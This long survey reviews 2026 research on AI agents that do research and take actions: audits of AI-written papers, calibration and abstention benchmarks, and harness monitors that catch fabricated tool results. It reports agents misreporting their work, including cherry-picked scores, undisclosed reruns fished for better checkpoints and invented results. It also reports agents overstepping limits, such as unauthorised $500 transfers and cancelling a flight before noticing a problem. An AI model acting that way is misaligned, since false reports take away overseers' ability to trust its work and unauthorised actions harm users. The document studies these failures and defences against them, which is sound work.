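Errors in research done by AI agents are hard to find by reading the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether language models could detect four kinds of flaw in automated research, including reporting only the most favourable results. With only the paper, the models did about as well as chance. They did much better with the logs and code, because logs also contain results that the paper leaves out. MLR-Bench, a benchmark from the same year, found that coding agents produced invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases, though the models it tested are now old.

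Three audits from 2026 cover more papers. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteer researchers to review the FARS papers. Meng and colleagues at Google audited their own system, ScientistOne, and four others. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on the results of published AI papers.

| Audit | What it compared | Papers | Share with a problem |
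|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Paper with code, logs and raw results | 140 | 28% |
| Meng and colleagues | Reported score with a new run | 60 | 30% |
| Meng and colleagues | Described method with code | 75 | 48% |
| Shen and colleagues | Report with code | 96 | 29% |
| Shen and colleagues | Reported score with a new run | 96 | 66% |

The 28% for FARS is the share of papers in which at least one reviewer flagged an integrity problem, which could be a non-existent reference or an unfair comparison. Like the other percentages, it is not a rate of invented results. Reviewers flagged fabricated or unverifiable results in 21 of the 282 reviews (7.4%). The true share of flawed papers could be higher than 28%, since 45 of the papers had only one reviewer. FARS checked the numbers in each draft against the saved results, but this check evidently missed some errors.

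Meng and colleagues explain most of their 18 mismatched scores. The clearest false reports came from Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2. In one case, the solution it submitted had scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which was the score of a different version from a later experiment. The log contradicts the paper, so this is a confabulated tool outcome. Meng and colleagues found four such cases and call them cherry-picking. In one of the four, however, the paper reported a score 4.7% lower than the real one on a task where higher is better, so the writing model may sometimes have mixed up its files.

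Other mismatches aren't evidence of a false report. Some programs from another system, AutoResearchClaw, crashed in the new run because helper files were missing, so they may have worked the first time. ScientistOne had no mismatched scores, but its developers designed the audit and had to adapt the other systems to tasks they weren't built for. One ScientistOne paper still described "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

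The 66% for AutoSOTA should be read with even more caution. Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects and set 92 aside, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. They reproduced the reported scores of 33 of the remaining 96, and many of the failures came from broken code or missing files. In one project, the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. They classed this case as blocked, because without the model nobody could tell whether the reported score was right.

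They also found that a report can give a correct score but describe the work falsely. In eight of the 33 projects with reproducible scores, the code did not match the report. Across all 96 projects, the most common mismatch was a method that worked differently from its description (ten projects), followed by leaks of test data or answers into development (seven). A leak makes a score misleading, even though the program did return it. Only one project had results typed directly into the code.

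### Epoch AI's research-automation test

The research organisation Epoch AI tested newer models on a harder task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each tried to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

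The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved. If SDPO raised a result by ten points, a method that raised it by 1.5 would score 15%. On a generous reading, Sol's method reached 35%, but it made training much slower. Epoch scored it at 15% after adjusting for training time and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Epoch scored Fable 5's method at 2%, and Owen and Bye say it failed to improve performance.

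Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, the same as the baseline, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs will average about 51.2. Fable 5 wrote during its work that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were.

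Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The high scores came from real runs, so this was selective reporting, not confabulation. Someone checking the numbers against the log would find that they all match, and would discover the problem only by looking for runs the write-up left out. The agents' transcripts show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, so missing information can't explain the omission. Owen and Bye still leave open how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

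Newer models that probably knew SDPO from training did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, although it had searched the code for that name. The test covers only one research problem, so the percentages don't measure research ability in general.

### Two research questions and two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors of those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was given. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for its own running costs and additional GPU time.

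The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Their main objection was to the research itself. The agents tested good initial ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then dropped them too early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When the data-shift agent's first attempts at a detector failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

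These were errors of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The agents had even given up more marketable claims that the evidence went against. During the work, however, subagents given tasks by the main agent invented or misrepresented results in five instances. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five.

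The two studies may seem to disagree about how honestly agents report research. A difference between models can't fully explain this, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had left its reruns out of the write-up for Epoch, and it reported a negative result without inventing a positive one. The goal may explain the difference, since Epoch's task gave the agent a score to beat, whereas a paper can report that an idea failed. This is only a guess, because one study had only one run of Sol and the other had only one task.

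The graders could have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the automated reviewers the agents consulted were mostly negative too, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which is enough for rejection without review.

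### Proofs that a computer can check

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after running several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

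Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. An author can leave a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof, but Lean issues a warning and lists the gap among the theorem's assumptions. If an agent falsely says a proof is complete, anyone with the file can find out by running Lean on it.

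People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well before the 2026 proof. Anyone can compare the theorem in the proof with that version. Reading the formal statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading the proof.

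The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean lets mathematicians rely on AI-generated work in this way. The theorem would still be proved even if Claude had described its argument wrongly in prose.

### Why experiments lack a complete check

A Lean file contains everything the proof depends on, apart from the shared library, which the kernel can also check. An experiment depends on data from outside the file, and on decisions about what to run and what to report. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) separates three jobs for an auditor: checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the input data.

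An auditor needs tests with known answers to check code, but the tests and answers can be wrong too. Experts who reviewed SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, found contradictory instructions, reference answers that nobody could reproduce, and tests that rejected correct solutions.

Checking a result usually means running the experiment again. That would expose the crashed run in the earlier example, but repeating one agent's work in Epoch's test could take up to 3,000 GPU-hours. Because of random variation, a rerun can also give a different score even when the original was reported accurately, and a matching score doesn't show that the code follows the method described in the paper.

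Input data are even harder to check. A program can find a missing column or an impossible value, but it can't detect from the file alone that a thermometer read two degrees too high.

Even if the work passes all three checks, its conclusion may go beyond the evidence. If the data-shift agent's code, scores and data were all sound, its failed attempts would still not show that a detector is impossible.

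## Calibration studies: how an agent can know its odds and still act unsafely

One possible remedy for overstated reports is to train agents to judge more accurately how likely they are to be right. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This is useful to the people who rely on the agent, but whether it should act also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which calibration doesn't measure.

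### The action threshold

Suppose an action gains *B* dollars if it succeeds and loses *L* dollars if it fails, while doing nothing costs nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, the average result of acting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *B*).

For example, an agent might save a company $10 of staff time by paying an invoice without help, but lose it $1,000 by paying the wrong account. The threshold is then 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. If the agent acts with a 95% chance of success, the company gains an average of 0.95 × $10 = $9.50 per payment and loses an average of 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, for a net loss of $40.50. Over 1,000 payments, 950 would go through, as the agent predicted, and the company would lose $40,500.

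The same 95% can be more than enough or far too low, depending on the loss:

| Loss if the action fails | Chance of success needed | Average result of acting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 33% | +$9.25 |
| $10 | 50% | +$9.00 |
| $100 | 91% | +$4.50 |
| $1,000 | 99% | −$40.50 |

Actions that someone can cheaply undo belong near the top of this table.

The threshold is even higher if the agent can ask for help. Suppose a colleague can always identify the right account, at a cost of $2 in working time. Asking then gains $8, and acting alone is better only if the chance of success is above 99.8%. An agent that is 99.5% sure should therefore ask, because acting alone would gain only $4.95 on average.

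None of this depends on how the agent works. The formula assumes that someone can quantify the loss from a failure and that only the average result matters. A company that could not survive one large loss would need a higher threshold.

### What an accurate confidence figure can miss

An agent that follows the threshold can still cause losses, because calibration is an average and may hide a group of cases in which the agent fails more often. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 refunds, and 950 succeed. If 900 of the refunds are domestic and 891 of those succeed, then only 59 of the 100 foreign refunds succeed. The agent is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 refunds but fails on 41% of the foreign ones.

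In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent could be perfectly calibrated by stating its overall success rate every time, but this would not show which actions are likely to fail. Telling likely successes from likely failures is a separate skill, called discrimination. A common way to measure it is to pair every success with every failure and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, where 50% is no better than chance.

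A false tool result can also make an agent too confident, even when its confidence is reasonable given what it has seen. Suppose the payment agent looks up account numbers and succeeds 99.5% of the time when the record is current. If 2% of the records are out of date and those payments always fail, its real chance of success is about 97.5%, which is below the threshold. A gap of two points might barely show up in a calibration test, and agents often accept degraded results without comment. Lin and colleagues note that a model cannot estimate this kind of uncertainty by examining itself, because the source is outside the model.

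The risk of failure also grows with the length of a task. If a task has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need a success rate of about 99.95%.

Real steps are rarely independent. If no two of the 20 steps fail in the same run, the task succeeds 80% of the time, and if they always fail together, it succeeds 99% of the time. Lin and colleagues give an example of two steps that depend on one coin toss. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. In both cases 50% is the right confidence for each step, but multiplying the two gives 25%, which is wrong for the task. These calculations also assume that a single failed step ruins the task, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes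 can do better.

### Agents that stop too late

The arithmetic shows that a calibrated agent can act unsafely, but only experiments can show how often agents go ahead when they should stop. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs only by one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a contradiction between two instructions, a failed tool or a risk that appears partway through. To pass, an agent must carry out the sound task and abstain on the other, by declining or asking a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that ignores the content and acts at random can expect at most 25%.

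The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models did the right thing on 80.6% of the sound tasks but only 59.1% of the tasks that required stopping.

The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the others, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Based on the threshold, Gemini is better suited to work where mistakes do little harm, and Opus to work where they do serious harm. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

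In one task, a traveller wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, leaving the traveller with no flight. They could have avoided this by working out the new booking first.

Some problems appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent had already received evidence of the problem in a tool result but continued anyway. In another kind of case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

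On tasks that called for stopping, Liu and colleagues found that agents refused in 63.0% of runs when the task would have changed records or files, and in 62.0% when it only asked for information. Agents that took the consequences of failure into account would presumably be more cautious when a task changes something.

The failures varied in how much harm they would do. In 19.7% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent neither stopped nor objected. In 17.8%, it held back but didn't tell the user why, which is unhelpful but does no direct damage. In 2.6% (115 runs), it went ahead and then gave a reply that a judge model classed as a refusal. Liu and colleagues consider these the most dangerous because the user may believe nothing has happened. However, the 2.6% is not a rate of made-up tool results, since some of the replies may be true. For example, an agent that cancels a flight and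 then says it cannot rebook may be telling the truth.

The study is also limited because its main test did not have agents estimate their chances of success. In the study, "calibrated" means having good judgement about when to act. The results therefore show that agents acted when they should have stopped, but not that they knew their odds. Language models generated the tasks, though three human reviewers each judged between 94% and 98% of a sample to be well designed.

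Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, come closer to separating knowledge from action. They tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84.4%) but responded correctly in only 26 (40.6%).

To respond correctly, the agent had to formally abandon the task for the right reason, without inventing a result. Some of the gap may therefore come from runs where the agent explained the obstacle clearly but didn't follow the required procedure. Even so, recognising a problem was not enough to produce the right response.

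### Market data and unpredictable questions

Agents may also act because the information they have looks authoritative. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. Aggarwal treated declining as the correct choice and varied how much market data the models received. A separate experiment on 24 market events included some invented data.

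| Experiment | What the model received | How often it chose to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 share-price questions | The question alone | 6.5% |
| | Two past prices | 14.8% |
| | A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| | A full panel for a different company | 3.5% |
| 24 market events | Prices and two indicators | 24.5% |
| | A fuller panel of real data | 37.6% |
| | A fuller panel of invented data | 36.8% |

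The invented panel used figures from other dates, adjusted to be consistent with one another. Since it raised the answer rate about as much as the real panel did, the accuracy of the data can't explain the increase. The models rejected a panel that was visibly about the wrong company, so they were not simply responding to the presence of numbers. In another test with seven models, the answer rate rose from zero with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

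The models could recognise that the questions were unpredictable. When Aggarwal told them to classify each question before choosing, they called the full-panel questions unpredictable 90% of the time. They answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had called unpredictable, counting both those with no data and those with the full panel. The instruction to classify cut the answer rate with a full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

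Despite the paper's title, the models' stated probabilities were poor. Aggarwal scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.250, and the models did worse, at 0.281. When they gave a probability between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time. The models correctly identified the questions as unpredictable but did not accurately estimate their odds of being right.

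Whether answering was a mistake is also debatable. The models chose from a menu and did not buy or sell anything, so there was no gain or loss to compare with the threshold. A model that answers "52%" expresses almost complete uncertainty, but Aggarwal counts this as a commitment. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the rate with a full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%.

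Averages also hide large differences between models. In the experiment with invented data, three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the increase, while four models never answered and three almost always did. How often a model answered also changed with the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.8% of the time with the fuller real panel, but never with the full panels in a later set of questions on cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 12.5% to 86.1% between the same two sets. Aggarwal worked alone, and the result needs to be replicated with agents that make real trades or payments.

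### How well agents know their odds

Many agents don't have accurate odds in the first place. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared how two kinds of tool affected a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model answered factual questions with a search tool and maths problems with a tool that runs code. The researchers then recorded how confident it had been on the questions it got wrong under all three conditions.

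| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (facts) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest the reason is that code often produces an error message when something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns some text, relevant or not. This fits the broken-tool experiments, in which an explicit error gave agents a reason to doubt a result.

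However, the tools were used on different kinds of question, so the subject matter could also explain the difference. Giving a model both tools for the same questions would be a better test. Even where code helped, the model was on average at least 86% confident in its wrong answers.

Larger models can be badly overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success 77% of the time.

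An agent that overestimates its odds this much would choose badly even with a perfect decision rule. If success gains $10 and failure loses $20, the agent should act only if its chance of success is above 67%. An agent that believes its chance is 77% will act, expecting to gain $3.10 on average. If its real chance is 22%, it will lose $13.40 on average.

Agents tended to distinguish successes from failures better when they estimated their odds before a task than when they reviewed the work afterwards, even though they had less information beforehand. Asking them to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. Asking only whether the work succeeded may therefore be a poor check on an agent's own report.

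Overconfidence can also build up during a task. Lin and colleagues tested four models over runs of up to 50 steps. Averaging over all the steps could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

### Separate scores for calibration and safety

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured calibration and safety separately in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each, and rated their confidence after finishing.

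To score calibration, the researchers grouped tasks by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. They scored discrimination separately. For safety, a judge model looked for violations of rules, such as wrong charges, unauthorised changes or failures to check a customer's identity. Each violation received a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

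This formula does not include the agent's confidence. An agent could be right in exactly 60% of the tasks where it claimed 60% confidence and still charge customers the wrong amount in many of the other 40%.

Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. So a model's confidence could match its average success rate more closely without better indicating which tasks it had failed.

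Recent models also broke the rules less often, so calibration and safety improved over the same period. This gives no reason to think that one comes at the expense of the other, but it doesn't show that better calibration made the models safer, because newer models differ in many other ways. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

A safety score can hide bad cases because, like a calibration score, it is an average. An agent with moderate violations (severity 0.5) in 10% of tasks scores 0.95, the same as an agent with the most serious violations in 5%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because rare, severe failures would disappear in the average.

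Errors in the test also affect these scores. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that correctly and confidently solves a task looks overconfident. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Calibration scores were markedly better on those 26 than on the full set.

### Difficulty and stakes

Some agents do respond to uncertainty without being told to. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty.

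This evidence from real use is encouraging but indirect. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which an agent may do when it is confident all of them would work. The finding also doesn't show whether Claude asked at the right moments or failed to ask when it should have.

A task's complexity also differs from the harm a failure would cause. Writing a compiler is hard, but a failed attempt may waste only time, whereas a single short command can delete a database. An agent that asks more questions on harder tasks is responding to a lower *p*. To act safely, it would also have to respond to a higher *L*, and AgentAbstain found no sign of that. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a useful follow-up would measure how often one agent asks questions when the possible loss changes but the difficulty doesn't.

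### Whether calibration training improves action

Training can make a model's confidence much more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. If the model states confidence *c*, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for calibration is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². The average reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success.

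In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, training reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained model's most confident steps were more often part of successful attempts than those of the untrained model or of a model trained only to state its confidence in the right format. The training did not reduce the model's overall success rate.

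The trained model could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling whether a particular attempt was going well. Hathidara also tested a version trained on recorded runs. In two of the three environments, a simple predictor that used only the step number and output length did at least as well as that version's confidence. The live agent was trained only once with each version of the reward.

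The improvement in Hathidara's experiment came from a rule that used the confidence to select steps. The experiment doesn't show that the agent would have held back on its own. Such a rule also needs a cut-off, and if failure is harmful enough, even the most confident tenth of an agent's actions may fall below it.

Calibration training can also make an agent less useful. Xuan and colleagues tried a reward that gave zero points to any answer stated with no confidence, whether it was right or wrong. On one set of factual questions, this cut the 3B model's calibration error from 0.610 to 0.027, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.2%. A different reward, which always gave at least one point for a correct answer and never more than zero for a wrong one, reduced the error to 0.192 and raised accuracy slightly, to 36.6%. The researchers tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller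 than the leading ones.

Aggarwal trained the action directly, teaching a 3B model when to answer and when to decline using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. The model then answered none of the 40 share-price questions, even with a full panel. It had not simply learned to refuse, because it answered all of a matching set of questions that the panel could resolve.

This success depended on the reply format. When the format left no room for written reasoning, the trained models stated 84.0% confidence on average in their answers to resolvable questions, but only 57.2% of those answers were right. One model, trained on slightly fewer cases, went back to answering unpredictable questions, and did so in all 48 cases about cryptocurrency and weather with a full panel. Training an agent to decline can therefore change its behaviour without making its confidence accurate.

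Another approach is to compare the likely consequences of each option. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved simulated tasks at 1,036 points and tried every available kind of action from each one: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They scored each outcome as

success − λ × cost − η × critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation, and η sets how heavily it counts, much as *L* does in the threshold. A small separate model learned to predict these outcomes and choose what kind of action the agent should take next.

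The benchmark's overall score rose modestly, by at most 0.0575. That score measures how well the agent completes tasks, so the increase doesn't show that critical errors became rarer. The predictions don't need to be calibrated probabilities, because the controller only has to rank the options correctly.

Chen and colleagues kept the model fixed and used an automated search to improve the harness, including its prompts and stopping rules. On the blocked command-line tasks used for the search, correct responses rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. On new retail tasks, a harness tuned the same way responded correctly in only 8 of 32 blocked cases, no more than before, and completed only 28.1% of the possible tasks, down from 59.4%. A version tuned for both goals still completed 59.4% of the possible tasks but responded correctly to only 10 of the blocked ones.

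None of these experiments trained an agent for calibration alone and then counted the harmful actions it chose by itself. Nor do they include a clear case like the agent in the $1,000 example, which knows its odds precisely and still acts when they are below the threshold. Arithmetic proves that such an agent would be unsafe, but researchers have observed only that agents often go ahead after receiving evidence that they should stop, and that many of them are also overconfident. Training evidence, mostly from small models, suggests that better calibration improves action when a rule compares the agent's confidence with the cost of failure. Someone has to supply that cost, because even a perfectly calibrated agent may not know it.

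## Tests of remedies: what reduces false reports and damage

Every tool call and result passes through the harness, so ordinary software can catch many errors even if the agent's judgement doesn't improve. The errors a check can catch depend on when it runs. Before a call, the harness can inspect the request and the environment. After the tool has returned, it can compare what the agent says with the result. Finding out whether the result itself was true requires checking the recorded state again.

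### Rejecting faulty calls before they run

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* describes a check that needs only the harness's list of tools and their schemas. It has four steps:

1. If the tool's name isn't on the list, reject the call.
2. If the call contains an argument that the schema doesn't declare, reject it.
3. If a required argument is missing, reject it.
4. If a value has the wrong type or falls outside the permitted range or options, reject it.

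A call that passes all four steps can run. In the refund example, the check would stop a call to an invented tool named `cancel_return` or a refund with the amount "all of it", but not a $245 refund on the wrong order.

The paper used prompts designed to provoke such errors and collected 322 invalid calls from ten models. Its full set of checks necessarily stops all 322, because the paper uses the same rules to decide which calls are invalid. The comparison of call formats is more informative. The ten models invented a tool three times with an interface that enforced schemas and 34 times when they wrote calls as plain JSON text. With plain text, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters made errors about as often as one with 8 billion.

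Some wrong calls still pass a schema check. The paper separately tested 400 scripted calls whose arguments belonged to a different tool, and 61 fitted the named tool's schema. For example, a tool that reads a file and a tool that deletes one may both take only a path.

Shan and colleagues' StateMirror checks whether a coding agent's assumptions about its environment are true before a command runs. It converts the command to a standard form, including the source code of any Python script the command would run. It then extracts the assumptions, tests each one with read-only lookups, and reports those that are false. If an agent writes `from dvc import DVC`, StateMirror looks for a package named `dvc` and then for something named `DVC` inside it. If it can't tell whether an assumption is true, it lets the call through.

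On 2,508 labelled actions, 94.0% of StateMirror's warnings were correct, and it caught 72.2% of the faulty calls. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action, whereas three language models took between 14 and 18 seconds and were less accurate. More than half of the actions in this test were faulty, which makes a high share of correct warnings easier to achieve. But the warnings were about as reliable in live use, where 46 of StateMirror's 50 warnings across 3,829 actions proved correct when the action ran.

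Agents also used the warnings well. When the researchers reran the affected tasks and blocked the faulty calls, the agent's first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases. On another 79 tasks, blocking faulty calls reduced running time by 15.8% and the amount of text processed by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking. This is plausible because most of these calls would have produced an error message, and agents often recover from those. StateMirror therefore saves time and money, but the study gives no reason to think it makes final reports more truthful.

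Calls that do the wrong thing without raising an error are more dangerous. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to insert text after line 12. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the text goes in the wrong place and nothing signals a problem. The instruction contains no text for the harness to compare with the file. An edit that quotes the neighbouring lines would allow that comparison.

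### Requiring the model to report failure

Sethi and colleagues tested a remedy that adds only a few sentences to the prompt. Before answering, the model must write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. It must choose `FAILED` if the tool returned no usable value, for example if it returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text.

With this instruction, dishonest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). The model improved on 92 questions and got worse on one. Two other instructions, which told the model to verify the result but didn't name a failure state, reduced the rate to 4.51% and 6.54%.

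According to the researchers, the original prompt told the model to answer from the tool's value and gave it no alternative, which the flag provides. The model also has to write the flag before the answer, and it is unlikely to invent a balance after writing `FAILED`. However, the instruction's list of unusable results closely matches the failures in the test, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model that `[REDACTED]` is not an answer. Testing the flag without the list would help separate these explanations.

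The flag also reduced dishonest answers with the prompts from three agent frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, they fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the eight subject areas held back for testing. Across all the areas, they fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents' prompt. The published tests of the flag all used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other models received only an instruction to verify the result. Fabrication fell in all three, but the drop was statistically significant in only two.

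A harness can read the flag with a simple text search. When the model wrote `FAILED`, more than 99.6% of its answers were honest. When it left the flag out, it fabricated in nearly half of its answers, so a missing flag is a useful warning. But every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. These figures don't show how often the flag would make a model reject good data.

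The flag also depends on the model recognising that the result is unusable. The honesty instruction in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* failed with partial data for the same reason, although it cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. The harness may be able to detect the problem for the model. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), software checks each result against a stated expectation and attaches a note to the original result if it finds a violation, such as a database reporting eight rows when the agent received only four. A note alone may not be enough, since the agents that Dip and colleagues tested mostly ignored warnings unless they also had permission to give no answer.

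### Comparing the answer with the tool results

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised. After a tool error, the monitor reviews each further step and can send the agent advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies four checks, three of them in ordinary code:

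- **Grounding:** The code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
- **Surface:** If the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the agent to restate its result.
- **Recomputation:** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, the code calculates it again from the rows the agent retrieved. It does this before grounding can reject the answer, because a correct total may not appear in any single result.
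- **Drift:** A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin correct work. The chance to revise matters because an earlier version of the check, which only asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

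The full monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the drift check, the share of correct answers was 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%. Llama 3.1 70B gained most, rising from 33% to 55% correct. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps. Most of the monitor's calls gave advice during the task, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model helping a weaker one. The experiment doesn't show how much the final checks would achieve alone.

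The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because no error had appeared to activate it. The final checks have a more basic limitation, because they compare the answer with what the tool returned and so can't detect that the tool returned the wrong thing. In the revenue task, recomputing the sum from the half of the rows that the agent received gives the same wrong total. If a hospital's tool returns Monday's blood result without a date, the value in the agent's note will also match the tool result exactly.

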